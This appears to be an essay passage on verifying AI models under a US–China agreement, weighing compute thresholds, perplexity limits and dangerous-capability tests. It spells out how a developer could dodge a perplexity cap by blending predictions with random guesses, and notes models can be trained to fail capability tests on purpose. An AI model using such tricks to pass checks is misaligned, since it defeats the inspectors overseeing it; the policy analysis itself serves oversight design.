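Inspectors can apply a limit on computing before a model exists, which is a great advantage. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, and better algorithms make it rougher. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed using perplexity instead, a measure on which better models score lower. This would test the finished model, so it would capture gains from better algorithms as well as from more chips.

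Jared Kaplan objects that developers could easily game the measure. The objection is serious for an international agreement because a government might help them do it. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 8 and the agreement forbids anything below 12. The developer could mix the model's predictions half and half with random guesses. Each correct word would then get about half its former probability, and perplexity would rise to about 16. The model would pass, and the developer could then remove the added step. Inspectors with full access to the model could undo the mixing, but such access could expose trade secrets, as could repeating a training run.

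The two countries would also have to agree on the test text. A model trained mostly on Chinese may predict English badly and still be excellent at writing software attacks. The score depends on how a model divides text into pieces, so inspectors would need to convert the results to a common unit, such as information per character. They would have to keep the text secret while letting both governments confirm that it was fair.

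Kaplan also objects that a perplexity limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning. This matters even if everyone is honest, because inspectors would find reinforcement learning the hardest kind of training to recognise.

Tests of a model's hacking skill, weapons knowledge or ability to evade control measure the danger most directly, and American and British institutes already run them. They are also the easiest to fail on purpose, because a developer would want a low score and could train its model to give one. A workable agreement would probably need both a computing threshold to decide which projects inspectors examine and tests of the finished model to decide whether it may go further. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could start with the tests, without agreeing on any limit, by having both countries run the same ones on the same openly available model and compare their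 results.
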